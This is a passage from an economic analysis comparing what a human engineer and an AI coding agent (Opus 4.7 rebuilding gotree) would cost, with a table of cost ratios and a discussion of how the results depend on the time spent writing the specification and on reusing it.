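| Both need four weeks of specification | $24,000 to $84,000 | $16,251 | 1.5 to 5.2 |
| The same, plus a week of review for the agent's code only | $24,000 to $84,000 | $20,251 | 1.2 to 4.1 |
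| The person needs one week of specification and the agent four | $12,000 to $72,000 | $16,251 | 0.7 to 4.4 |

Once the specification has a cost, the agent's price has little effect on the ratio. If the agent were free, the ratio in the third row would be 1 + *H*/*S*, where *H* is the engineer's implementation time and *S* the specification time. That gives 1.5 for 2 weeks of implementation and 5.25 for 17 weeks. The hourly rate then has little effect either, because it applies to nearly all the costs on both sides. At the $143.61 an hour that Kwa and colleagues used, the third row is still 1.5 to 5.2, though the first becomes 46 to 389.

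The four weeks of specification are an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. With one week the range is 2.8 to 17, and with twelve weeks it is 1.2 to 2.4. The last row of the table may be the most realistic for an engineer who knows the field, who can settle many details while coding without writing them down. In that case, the agent could cost more than the person for a program that takes only two weeks to write.

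Reusing the specification makes the agent cheaper relative to an engineer. Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree in several languages, and each further version would cost about $251 if it went as smoothly as the first. If an engineer needed the full 2 to 17 weeks for a second version as well, two versions would cost 1.9 to 9.2 times as much by hand as with the agent. An engineer who had just written the first version would probably write the second faster, so these ratios are upper limits.
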